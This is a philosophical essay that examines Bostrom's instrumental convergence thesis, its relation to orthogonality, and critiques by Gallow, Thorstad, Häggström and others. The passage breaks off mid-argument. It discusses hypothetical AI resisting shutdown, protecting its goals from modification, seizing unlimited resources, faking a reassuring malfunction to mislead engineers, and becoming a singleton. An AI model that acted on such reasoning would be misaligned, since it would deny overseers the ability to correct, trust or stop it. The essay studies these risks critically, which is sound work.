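# Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis and how strongly he states it

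## What does the thesis say, and what is it for?

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that intelligent agents with very different aims may well end up pursuing the same things, because some things, such as staying in existence or having more resources, help with a great many aims. It is meant to describe how such agents are likely to behave when nobody knows what they ultimately want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), then restated it with small changes in chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Both works are mainly about superintelligence, a hypothetical machine intellect far beyond any human's. The thesis has since become a standard part of the case that such a machine could be dangerous.

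A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value, or instrumental goal, is something worth having or pursuing because it helps to achieve a final goal. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, a companion web page to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives the example of motorists, who are heading for all sorts of places but almost all need to stop for fuel at some point. None of them wants petrol for its own sake, but someone who knows only that they are driving can still predict a good deal about where they will stop. The prediction fails for a driver with a full tank and two miles to go.

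Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent can be intelligent in this sense even if its goals are bad or insane. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for any that fall on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be superb at arranging his life around it, which would be enough to make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

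### From drives to instrumental values

The underlying idea is older than the name. In *The Basic AI Drives*, written for a 2008 conference, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to improve themselves, make their goals explicit and act on them in an economically rational way, protect those goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives" because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Careful designers might therefore override them, but he expected them in almost any system designed without care.

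Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, explains the reasoning with a chess example. If your goal is to play good chess, and you play no chess once someone has turned you off, then you should try to stop people from turning you off. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble understanding this. The goal of playing good chess is enough to give a chess-playing robot a reason to avoid being turned off, even if it doesn't fear death and nobody has programmed it to want to survive.

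Bostrom calls Omohundro's papers pioneering and says that the underlying idea is the same as his own, but he explains in a footnote that he avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge that willpower may occasionally resist. He gives the example of tax returns, which most people in modern societies have reason to file whatever their goals, because failing to do so brings trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else. Yet no one would say that a typical human being has a drive to fill out tax forms. The distinction affects how one pictures the danger, since an agent that guards its own existence for instrumental reasons may do so without any feeling about the matter, and it will stop as soon as those reasons no longer apply.

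### The official statement

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) treats one sentence of the 2012 paper (p. 76 in the journal) as a leading statement of the thesis. That sentence contains several claims, which are easier to judge one at a time.

The thesis opens with the words "Several instrumental values can be identified which are convergent". So there is more than one such value, and people can name them before they meet a particular agent. If they couldn't, the thesis would not help them predict anything.

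Bostrom then explains that a value is "convergent" if its "attainment" would make the agent more likely to achieve its goal. Attainment means having the thing, as opposed to pursuing it. Any increase in that likelihood counts, and the definition leaves out the effort or resources needed to get the thing.

The increase must hold "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". These are separate requirements, and an instrumental goal can meet the first without meeting the second. Filing a tax return, for example, serves many different final goals, but only where there is an income tax. Bostrom puts no figure on either range and gives no method for counting goals or situations.

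The thesis ends with a step from usefulness to behaviour, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued" by many intelligent agents. Thorstad calls the part before this step Goal Realization and the part after it Goal Pursuit. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes the same distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*. Plainer names are the usefulness claim (having certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals) and the pursuit claim (many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things). Much of the later dispute is about whether the first claim implies the second.

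The 2014 version of the sentence, which Gallow quotes from page 109 of the book, differs only at the very end, where "many intelligent agents" becomes "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". This is a modest improvement, because even a vast number of agents could be a tiny fraction of all possible agents and much alike, whereas a broad spectrum at least implies variety. "Situated" is a reminder that an agent acts in particular circumstances. Neither version of the sentence contains the word "most", though Bostrom uses looser and stronger wordings close by.

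Bostrom names five values that he thinks fit the description, and he attaches exceptions or conditions to them:

- **Self-preservation.** An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by being around.
- **Goal-content integrity**, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals. If it comes to want something else, it will stop working for what it wants now.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning and better information tend to produce better decisions.
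- **Technological perfection.** Better technology turns the same inputs into more of whatever the agent values.
- **Resource acquisition.** Matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any project.

Bostrom's list overlaps a great deal with Omohundro's, but Bostrom gives technology its own heading and has no separate entry for rational economic behaviour.

### Why it comes paired with the orthogonality thesis

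Both texts present the orthogonality thesis before the instrumental convergence thesis. The orthogonality thesis says that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals orthogonal because he pictures them as the perpendicular axes of a graph, on which nearly every point represents a possible agent. For example, a superintelligence could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of calculating the decimals of pi forever.

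Bostrom words the thesis with "more or less" to allow for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complex motivations, since these take up memory. For an agent to count as having certain motivations at all, they may need to play a part in its decisions, which also takes processing power. And an intelligent mind that can modify itself might not stay intelligent for long if it has an urgent desire to be stupid. Bostrom regards these as weak constraints, and they leave most combinations of intelligence and motivation possible.

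In his fourth footnote, Bostrom notes a larger limit, that the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is logically possible. It doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing, even if they knew how to build the intelligence, or that all goals are equally likely to arise. Bostrom does believe that a simple goal such as calculating pi would be easier to build in than human-like values, but that is a separate claim about engineering and needs its own support. Gallow mentions the obvious worry that a system trained for a particular task is more likely to end up wanting to do that task than to have any of the countless other possible desires, but he sets it aside for the sake of argument. Stuart Armstrong, also a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defends a narrower version of orthogonality and does address the practical side. He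 argues that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals.

If the orthogonality thesis is true, we can't infer from a superintelligence's intelligence alone that it will care about knowledge, justice, or the welfare of others. Bostrom lists three ways to predict its behaviour nonetheless. If its designers are competent enough to give it a stable goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If it is a copy of a human mind, such as a detailed brain emulation, it may inherit that person's motivations, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. If neither kind of information is available, we can still ask what would be useful for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and the instrumental convergence thesis is meant to answer that question.

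This last method requires the least knowledge about the agent. Bostrom thinks it works better the more intelligent the agent is, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would actually serve its goals. But in the 2014 book he adds that there might be important instrumental reasons that humans have never thought of and that only an extremely intelligent agent would discover. Such an agent would be harder to predict.

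The theses also give cause for alarm only in combination. If only orthogonality were true, a superintelligence that wanted nothing but the decimals of pi might be harmless. Convergence alone would leave open the possibility that a superintelligence would gather vast resources and spend them on human welfare. Together, the theses imply that a machine could have no interest in people and a reason to take what they depend on. Bostrom concludes that no one can blithely assume that the pi calculator would keep out of humanity's way. That is weaker than predicting that it would interfere, though the book goes considerably further when it describes catastrophe as a "default outcome".

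### Does the wider argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the conclusion of the wider argument for existential risk from AI does not follow, because its two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they give the premises as the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the orthogonality thesis. They accept each premise on a suitable reading. The first requires general intelligence, the human kind and a lot more of it. Bostrom accordingly defines a superintelligence in *Superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find means to a given end.

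Müller and Cannon consider whether a single meaning of intelligence could work for both orthogonality and the premise about control, and they try each meaning in turn. General intelligence, as humans have it, includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. A person whose upbringing left him with the goal of counting sand grains could think it over and give it up, and a machine that outdoes humans across the board should be able to do the same. On that reading, orthogonality looks doubtful. If intelligence is instrumental, the problem is the premise about control. Programs already play Go far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they have no grasp of anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about things outside the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off.

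The instrumental convergence thesis leads one to expect exactly this sort of thought. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think it, and can go on to think that killing all humans would improve its chances, would never think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to draw a line between the thoughts such a system can have and those it can't. They add that they could well be wrong, and that badly designed instrumental AI might do very great damage in any case.

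The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He argues that a superintelligent Go player could consider the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, without accepting it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon consists of green cheese. To an agent that cares only about winning games, "negative utility" could only mean fewer games won, and in that sense the thought about killing humans is false.

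Häggström points out that an agent deciding whether to revise its final goal needs some standard for judging which goal is better, and the standard it has is its present goal. If a machine whose goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible considers caring about ecosystems instead, it will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips. In most situations, that means keeping the goal it has. This is goal-content integrity, one of Bostrom's five values, so Häggström is using part of the convergence thesis to defend the orthogonality thesis. But in unusual cases, changing the goal leads to more paperclips. In one of Häggström's stories, the paperclip maximiser changes its goal because a more powerful machine promises it a mountain of a hundred million billion paperclips if it does, and threatens to smash it and every paperclip in reach if it refuses.

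Häggström concedes that all this could fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and admits that his own reasoning is a little circular here, since it assumes the stable final goals that the Tall Order would undermine. He doubts the Tall Order but cannot rule it out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Even if the Tall Order is true, he notes, the objective morality might not favour human survival.

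In 2012, Bostrom gave a different answer, that an agent might be excellent at means-ends reasoning yet lack a faculty it needs to comprehend moral facts. This is hard to reconcile with the definition in his later book, because ethics is presumably one of the domains in which a superintelligence outdoes humans. Häggström's version is better because his machine understands ethics perfectly well but isn't moved by it.

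Häggström seems to be right about the charge of ambiguity, short of the Tall Order. Müller and Cannon need a machine that changes its final goals as a result of thinking about them, not just one that can think about them. When they consider an agent with moral insight but no moral motivation, they mostly answer that its defenders would have to argue for it. A smaller point from their Go program example survives the reply, which is that skill within a narrow task, however great, does not lead an agent to protect itself or gather resources. The agent must also be able to see its own situation from outside the task, and Bostrom includes that ability by ending his definition of intelligence with "in general".

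## What exceptions and conditions does Bostrom allow?

Bostrom argues for most of the five values in only a few sentences, and he often spends longer on the circumstances in which the argument fails. These limits affect how much anyone can infer from the thesis. Thorstad points out that an agent could want more money or power without wanting them enough to disempower humanity permanently, and many of Bostrom's conditions concern how far an agent would go.

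### Staying in existence and keeping one's goals

Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stay in existence because its final goal extends into the future. This reason disappears if the goal concerns only the present. In a commentary on chapter 7 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher gives the example of an agent that wants only to destroy itself at once. He adds that an agent with a future goal has reason to stay in existence only until it achieves the goal or becomes certain that it must destroy itself to do so.

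In 2012, Bostrom wrote that even agents with no intrinsic interest in survival would, under a fairly wide range of conditions, care about it "to some degree". In the 2014 book, he changed "even agents" to the more cautious "many agents" but dropped "to some degree". The second change matters more, because an agent that cares only to some degree might let people switch it off if it stood to lose more than it gained by resisting. The 2014 sentence doesn't rule this out, but someone who reads only that version could easily miss it.

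A program that can copy itself or move to another machine also has little reason to protect any one copy, as long as something with the same goals carries on. Bostrom imagines populations of such agents swapping memories and skills so freely that it would be hard to say where one ended and the next began. It might then make more sense to tell them apart by their values than by their bodies or memories. In chapter 8 of the 2014 book, he adds that an AI may not mind its own termination if it expects its programmers to build a new system with similar goals. It might even malfunction in some reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it afterwards trust the next system more. An AI that doesn't resist termination is therefore not necessarily safe.

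Bostrom regards goal-content integrity, or keeping one's present final goals, as in a sense more fundamental than survival, at least for software. The argument for it doesn't cover instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will routinely change as it learns more. He also lists four kinds of situation in which an agent may decide to change its final goals.

Two of these cases arise because of other agents. If others can see what an agent's goals are, it may benefit from having different ones, which Bostrom calls social signalling. For instance, someone might refuse to make a deal with the agent because they expect it to back out once it has what it wanted. The agent could solve this by making it a final goal to honour its commitments and letting the other party verify the change. In the second case, others care what the agent's goals are, and it may have a reason to change them to satisfy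 or frustrate that preference. Häggström's paperclip maximiser, which gives up its goal in exchange for a mountain of paperclips, is an example of this second case.

An agent on its own may also have reasons to change its final goals. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the sort of agent that acts out of compassion. Or storing part of its goal may take more memory than that part is worth. For example, an AI that runs a harbour may as well delete its long and detailed preferences about how to unload ships from Mars if they will almost certainly never affect a decision.

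In a footnote, Bostrom adds the case of an agent that follows evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action that would be the best evidence that things will go well. If such an agent believes that agents much like itself exist elsewhere in the universe, it might adopt the final goal of helping them, because that would be evidence that they had adopted the goal of helping it. He points out that it could get the same result by acting as if it had this goal, without changing its final goals.

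People sometimes willingly change their final goals. Someone who decides to have a child may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't much like children now. Bostrom suggests that this person may already want to become someone who cares in this way, or may want experiences and a role in life that they can't have without the change.

Danaher, in the IEET commentary, finds the signalling case odd because he would expect the agent to keep its real goals and feign others to its partners. That is probably right if the partners can't inspect the agent's goals, but Bostrom's example depends on their being able to, and then the pretence would fail. Danaher also worries that if agents can alter their final goals this easily, Bostrom's wider argument is weaker, because it seems to assume that final goals are stable and overwhelming. This objection is better,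 but limited. In the 2014 version, Bostrom presents these as cases where deliberately changing its final goals is the best way for an agent to serve the goals it already has. As in Häggström's story, the agent uses its old goals to judge whether new ones are worth having, so there is no particular reason to expect it to drift towards kindness. The exceptions do make it harder to infer an agent's later goals from its present ones.

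### Better minds and better technology

Bostrom expects many types of agent to want to improve their own minds and collect information, because better reasoning tends to produce better decisions. But he sees no general reason for them to seek improvements that wouldn't help. His example is the Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss to someone whose probabilities are inconsistent. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't. He should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells him both takes £1.20 and pays out £1 whatever the weather. But if the man never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, he loses little by leaving his beliefs as they are, and he saves the effort of correcting them.

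Whether knowledge is worth having also depends on the situation. An agent that can consult reliable experts may need little knowledge of its own. Learning takes time, and storing knowledge takes space. Some agents may prefer not to know certain things, and others may do better in negotiations if their partners know they lack some information. In the standard formal model, the value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do with it than without it. This is never negative, since the agent can always ignore what it has learned. Bostrom objects that the model assumes that nobody values or disvalues knowledge for its own sake and that agents can't see into each other's minds, and that such assumptions often fail. He also gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

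Bostrom makes a much stronger claim about what he calls a "special case", in which an agent has fairly unbounded final goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Improving its mind could then let it shape the whole future according to its preferences, so it would place a very high value on cognitive enhancement. Bostrom says this is true "at least" in this case, which leaves open that there are others, but he doesn't argue for any.

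Bostrom also qualifies his claim that agents have instrumental reasons to seek better technology. Faster algorithms let a software agent think more quickly on the same hardware, and better engineering lets an agent build more things with less material and energy. But the agent has to weigh these benefits against the resources needed to obtain the technology, learn to use it, and integrate it with what it already has. A new technology may also leave some agents worse off. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the Luddite handloom weavers, who expected the looms to make their skills obsolete, may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose them.

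Bostrom concludes that technological perfection is a widely convergent goal only if a technology is judged in its social context and by the agent's final goals. This is sensible, but it makes the thesis less useful for prediction. To know whether a particular loom is an improvement for an agent, one has to know something about what the agent wants, and the thesis was meant for cases where nobody knows that.

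The difficulty is smaller for what Bostrom calls a singleton, meaning here a superintelligent agent without serious rivals that can settle global policy alone. He thinks that a singleton would have reason to perfect whatever technologies help it to reshape the world, probably including space colonisation and very precise manufacturing. Even so, he gives five reasons in a footnote why it might leave some technology undeveloped, and he keeps all five in the 2014 book:

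- It foresees no use for the technology.
- The technology costs too much for what it would bring, perhaps because the singleton cares much less about later benefits than about earlier ones.
- It has a final value that requires it to abstain.
- It isn't sure of its own stability. A world government might avoid technology that would help rebels, or that would make weapons of mass destruction easy to produce if the government fell apart.
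- It has made a binding commitment not to develop the technology, and the commitment still holds even though the technology would now be convenient.

He adds that a singleton would lack some of the reasons for developing technology that exist today, because it has nobody to race against.

### Resources, and the agent that wants 32 paperclips

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might seek vast resources even if it had no social position to keep up. People tend to gather far more than they need to live on, partly for comfort but largely for status, friends and influence. He calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that an agent without these social motives would stop at a modest amount, such as enough computing power to run its mind. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into almost anything it wanted, including faster computers, backup systems, defences, or whole new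 civilisations. Acquiring more resources would also take very little effort. Once the agent had built and launched a single working von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself, the copies could gradually colonise much of the observable universe, provided that nobody else was living there.

When expansion takes so few resources, even a small benefit justifies it. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use resources from the rest of the cosmos to build computers that work out how best to run the planet, and ever stronger fortifications around it.

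One might expect an impatient agent to stop expanding eventually. If it discounts the future at a steady rate, then resources that it will collect in a hundred million years are worth practically nothing to it today. Bostrom answers that the cost of sending out a probe at that time is practically nothing today, too. He puts this in words, but a formula makes it easier to follow. If a probe costs *c* and brings in resources worth *R* after a delay *d*, and the discount rate is *r*, then launching it at time *t* has a present value of

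e^(−rt) × (R·e^(−rd) − c).

The factor in front shrinks as *t* grows, but the part in brackets stays the same, so if one probe is worth launching now, a similar one will be worth launching later. If the discount rate is high enough, the part in brackets is negative and the agent never starts launching probes. Impatience can therefore be a good reason not to develop a technology, but it is not a reason to stop using one that has proved worthwhile.

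In another footnote, Bostrom extends the argument to goals that sound easy to satisfy. He imagines an agent whose final goal is "to make 32 paperclips" and which maximises expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. After making the paperclips, the agent can't be perfectly certain that it has made no mistake, so it uses extra resources to check them and correct any that fall short. It then keeps acquiring resources so that it can go on checking. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent continues unless some other action has a higher expected utility.

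How many times the agent checks its work depends on how much each check reduces the value of the outcome. As a made-up example, suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, the agent is 99.9% sure it has succeeded after making the paperclips, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining probability of failure. The first check raises the probability of success to 99.99%, a gain of 0.0009. The second adds 0.00009, and the third adds 0.000009. If checks don't reduce the value at all, another one is always worth making. If each check reduces it by 0.00005, the agent will make two and skip the third.

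Bostrom does include this condition, saying that the agent could pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". What counts as a relevant cost is less obvious. An agent that cares about nothing except 32 paperclips won't mind how much electricity it uses or how many people have to go without. For a cost to matter to it, the agent must have some other final goal, such as saving energy, or the checking must put the paperclips themselves at risk.

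A risk of that kind could easily stop a weak agent, though an agent that nobody can oppose would not face it. In the example, all further checks together can add at most 0.001 to the probability of success. If seizing a power station to run them carried a 1% chance that people would destroy the paperclips, the weak agent would do better not to seize it.

The footnote is missing from chapter 7 of the 2014 book, but Bostrom uses larger versions of the example in the main text of chapter 8. There, an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips may go on counting and inspecting them indefinitely. He says an AI whose goal is to make *at least* a million has "nothing to be lost" by continuing production, so what was a condition in 2012 is now part of the scenario. He makes an exception for an AI with a special kind of motivation system, or one whose goal penalises far-reaching effects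 on the world.

Bostrom is less hopeful about an AI that stops searching once it finds a plan with, say, a 95% chance of success. It might decide to build one factory. But the first plan it thinks of could also be the one that maximizes the chance of success, which could involve building galaxy-sized computers, because that plan also meets the 95% threshold.

### Where there are rivals

Bostrom says that agents without the technology to acquire resources efficiently, or to turn them into useful infrastructure, may often find it not worth using any of what they have to get more. The same may hold for agents that compete with others of similar power. For example, if rivals have already taken the accessible parts of the cosmos, a latecomer may have nothing left to colonise.

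A superintelligence that only suspects that others exist has a harder problem, and Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands the strategic considerations involved. He thinks they may importantly qualify everything he has said about convergent reasons. In a footnote, he raises the possibility that the agent suspects it lives in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence. Its reasons for action would then depend on its guesses about the simulator.

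Chapter 9 of the 2014 book develops this thought. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible may largely ignore the possibility that it is in a simulation, because it could probably make far fewer paperclips in one. But an AI that would be content with 45 virtual paperclips could get everything it wants inside a simulation. If it thinks that most simulators reward cooperation, it may cooperate with its makers, even if it isn't in a simulation and could take over the world. Believing in a rival would be enough to have this effect, even if the AI had never met one.

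In the draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) takes the idea of unseen rivals much further. He argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale, such as simulators, distant civilisations or gods. The host may have norms, and a superintelligence would have prudential reasons to respect them if its own prospects depended on doing so. These reasons would be convergent, since they would apply to agents with many different goals, but they could favour restraint over limitless expansion. Nobody knows whether such norms exist or what they require, so it is unclear how much restraint they would favour.

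The draft also suggests that the host might care how easily resources can satisfy a newcomer's goals. Human values do fairly well by this standard, because most of us would much rather have one galaxy to use for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred.

Rivals and partners restrain an agent only while it has something to gain or lose from them. At the end of the 2012 paper, Bostrom allows that people might create a situation in which an agent calculating pi gets the most digits by promoting human welfare. If it later expected more digits from destroying humanity, the same instrumental reasoning would lead it to turn on people at once.

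Even when we know an agent's situation, we can't tell from its convergent reasons what it will actually do. Bostrom emphasises that an agent may recognise such a reason and still be hard to predict, because it may think of ways to act on it that don't occur to us. A superintelligence might even use physical phenomena that nobody has discovered yet. Even with an ordinary goal like money, an agent could earn it, steal it, or persuade someone to leave it a fortune, and we can't predict which just from knowing that it wants money.

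Bostrom makes his strongest claims about a singleton, or an agent on its way to becoming one. These claims concern unlimited resource acquisition, perfecting technology, and placing a very high value on cognitive enhancement. Two of the exceptions to goal-content integrity would also have little relevance to a singleton, since it needs no trading partners and nobody can punish it for having unpopular goals. This pattern makes sense because other agents are held back by opposition and by what they must give up to pursue these goals, and a singleton faces the least of both.

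The five values alone don't imply that there will ever be a singleton. Bostrom argues for that separately in chapter 6 of the 2014 book, saying that one project will probably gain a decisive lead if AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence fairly quickly. Someone who instead expects many AI systems of similar ability can accept what he says about the five values and still expect those systems to spend much of their effort on trade, alliances, and monitoring one another.

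## Is it a conceptual claim or a claim about likelihood?

Bostrom words the thesis in at least four ways in the 2012 paper, and they differ a good deal in strength.

| Place in the paper | Which agents | What Bostrom expects |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | A superintelligence with a goal such as calculating pi | We "cannot blithely assume" that it would keep out of humanity's way |
| Official statement | "many intelligent agents" | They are "likely" to pursue the convergent values |
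| Sentence introducing the official statement | "almost any intelligent agent" | It is "likely" to pursue certain instrumental goals |
| Abstract | Sufficiently intelligent agents with "any of a wide range of final goals" | They "will pursue similar intermediary goals" |

The wording in the conclusion commits Bostrom to very little, since even a one-in-twenty chance that a pi calculator would interfere with people would make it rash to assume that it wouldn't. The official statement of the thesis is stronger because it predicts behaviour, but only for "many" agents, whereas the sentence before it covers nearly all of them. Bostrom joins the two with "We can formulate this thesis as follows", as if they were equivalent. But the "wide range" of final goals in the official statement need not be a majority, just as a wide range of dishes contain peanuts even though most don't.

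The abstract is harder to rank. Bostrom drops "likely" but goes back to a wide range of final goals instead of almost all. He also leaves out the condition about situations, although much of the paper is about situations in which an agent would not pursue these instrumental goals. An abstract has to be short, so it would be unfair to hold him to its exact wording.

Later writers have tended to use the stronger wordings. Thorstad collects several versions in a footnote. The philosopher Leonard Dung keeps Bostrom's "wide range" for both goals and situations, but Richard Ngo and Adam Bales attribute to Bostrom the claim that some instrumental goals are useful for "achieving almost any final goal". That wording has a basis in Bostrom's introductory sentence, but not in his official statement. Neither Dung's version nor Ngo and Bales's includes a claim about what agents are likely to do.

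Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further on the If Anyone Builds It page. They write that many dangerous strategies are useful for "the vast majority of possible terminal goals", and that a superintelligence is likely to converge on them whatever its goals. They say that the word "almost" matters, because a superintelligence that deeply cares about humans is possible. Such a machine would be an exception to the danger, but it would still find energy and computers useful. They also assume a machine with many strange preferences, some so open-ended that it could never fully satisfy them. More resources would obviously help that machine, but Bostrom's official statement does not make this assumption.

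### From useful to pursued

Bostrom moves from the usefulness claim to the pursuit claim with the single word "implying". Gallow thinks this is a bad inference. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on its costs, risks and alternatives as well as its usefulness.

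Gallow finds the same gap in informal talk about what a superintelligence "will be incentivised" to do. The phrase can mean that the machine would benefit from having something, or that it would be rational for the machine to pursue it. People tend to argue that the machine would benefit and then draw conclusions about how it will behave.

He also considers a reply he has heard in conversation, that a superintelligence could acquire resources and technology at much lower cost than we do. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is assuming something about its desires. This answer doesn't seem to work for some costs. The energy needed to launch a probe is a physical quantity, and an agent with a single distant goal gives up only what that energy could otherwise have done for the goal. If the probe brings in a million times the energy it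 used, that is a small sacrifice for a great many goals. But Gallow is right about agents that care about how they get things or what the probe would disturb.

Even when the benefits of pursuing something clearly outweigh the drawbacks for one of an agent's goals, the agent may have other goals that count against it. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Bostrom writes of "the agent's goal" in the singular, which makes this easy to overlook.

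Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines the argument that agents are likely to avoid shutdown because self-preservation is useful for a wide range of goals. He objects that this premise deals with one goal at a time, while an agent acts on its whole set of goals. Suppose a machine wants to cure a disease and also to respect people's wishes. Resisting shutdown would help with the first goal but hinder the second. The argument needs a premise about sets of goals and an account of how agents weigh goals that conflict.

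A defender of Bostrom could say that "the agent's goal" means everything it wants, weighted by importance. That removes the difficulty with the inference but makes the usefulness claim harder to support. A machine can't cure anyone once it is off, but this no longer shows that staying on serves its goal, because the goal now includes everything else it wants.

Agents can also fail to notice what would serve their goals. As Bostrom says, greater intelligence helps with this. But it won't remove an agent's other goals, and it also helps the agent notice when the drawbacks of getting something useful outweigh the benefits.

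"Implying" is therefore too strong if Bostrom means it follows logically that agents are likely to pursue what is useful to them, but it is reasonable if he means only that usefulness is evidence that they will. Knowing that something would help an agent gives us more reason to expect the agent to pursue it. How much more depends on the agent's other goals and on what it would have to give up.

### The case for each reading

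Bostrom gives no data for the thesis. He argues mostly from the concept of means-end reasoning, which suggests he is making a conceptual claim. On this reading, anything that counts as an intelligent agent with a goal for the future has a reason to continue existing to achieve it. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) similarly describes the classical view as treating instrumental goals as "structural properties of optimisation".

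Philosophers had used this form of argument long before anyone applied it to AI. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* gives several examples. On a common reading of Kant, beings with limited powers will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so they all have a reason to want a world in which people help one another. John Rawls argued that there are "primary goods" that a rational person would want whatever their idea of a good life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), some have suggested that a tendency to take suitable means is part of what makes something a desire or an intention. If so, a machine that never took any steps towards a goal wouldn't have that goal.

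Later writers added power to Bostrom's list, but the claim that power is useful can become true by definition. Gallow points out that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, then having more of it is always useful. He thinks this tells us little, because birthday candles would never be a disadvantage either if they cost nothing, and that is no reason to expect superintelligent machines to use them. We would also have to know what a machine wanted before we could tell what would count as power for it.

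Bostrom's claim about resources is empirical rather than true by definition. Whether matter and energy can serve almost any goal depends on what technology can turn them into, which is a question about physics and engineering.

Bostrom's wording mostly favours reading the thesis as a claim about likelihood. He writes that convergent values "increase the chances" of success and that agents are "likely" to pursue them. His exceptions also fit this reading. If there could be even one machine that wanted only to destroy itself at once, a claim about what every intelligent agent must do would be false, but a claim about what agents are likely to do could still be true. Gallow explicitly reads the thesis this way.

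However, "increase the chances" and "likely to be pursued" refer to different probabilities. When Bostrom says that resources increase an agent's chances, he is comparing its prospects with and without them, and we can do this for one goal at a time. When he says that agents are likely to pursue resources, he is telling us what to expect of agents whose goals we don't know. For that, we also need to know how likely each goal is. In symbols, if *M* is the means and *g* stands for each possible final goal in turn,

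P(agent pursues M) = Σ P(g) × P(agent pursues M, given g).

Suppose there are a hundred possible goals. Agents with any of ninety goals always pursue resources, and agents with any of the other ten never do. If all the goals are equally likely, the probability that an unknown agent pursues resources is 90%. If developers instead give nineteen out of twenty machines one of the other ten goals, the probability is 5%. The range of goals that resources would serve is the same in both cases.

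Bostrom gives no probabilities for goals or situations. The orthogonality thesis can't supply them because it is only about what is possible. Gallow thinks there is a natural way to spread probabilities over desires, but he knows of none for the decisions an agent might face. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "an element of truth" in the claim about power but doubts that it lets us predict much without substantive information about an agent's final goals.

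The strength of the thesis also depends on what "likely" means. Gallow looks for a weak kind of convergence, in which an agent choosing among five options has a better than one-in-five chance of choosing a particular one. An option with a 25% chance would count, even though the agent would probably choose something else. Bostrom appears to mean something stronger, since he writes that agents are likely to pursue the convergent values, not just likelier to pursue them than some alternative.

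The thesis is best read as a mixture of the two. The claim that certain instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals rests on reasoning about means and ends, together with some general facts about the world. The claim that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those instrumental goals is about likelihood. Some critics dispute even the reasoning about means and ends.

### Do extreme resources promote most goals?

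Sharadin challenges Bostrom's suggestion, at the end of the 2012 paper, that a machine with a goal like calculating pi would often have an instrumental reason to acquire unlimited resources. Almost everyone agrees that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals. Sharadin asks what it means to promote a goal. The obvious answer is to make the goal more likely to be achieved, but then one has to specify what that likelihood is being compared with.

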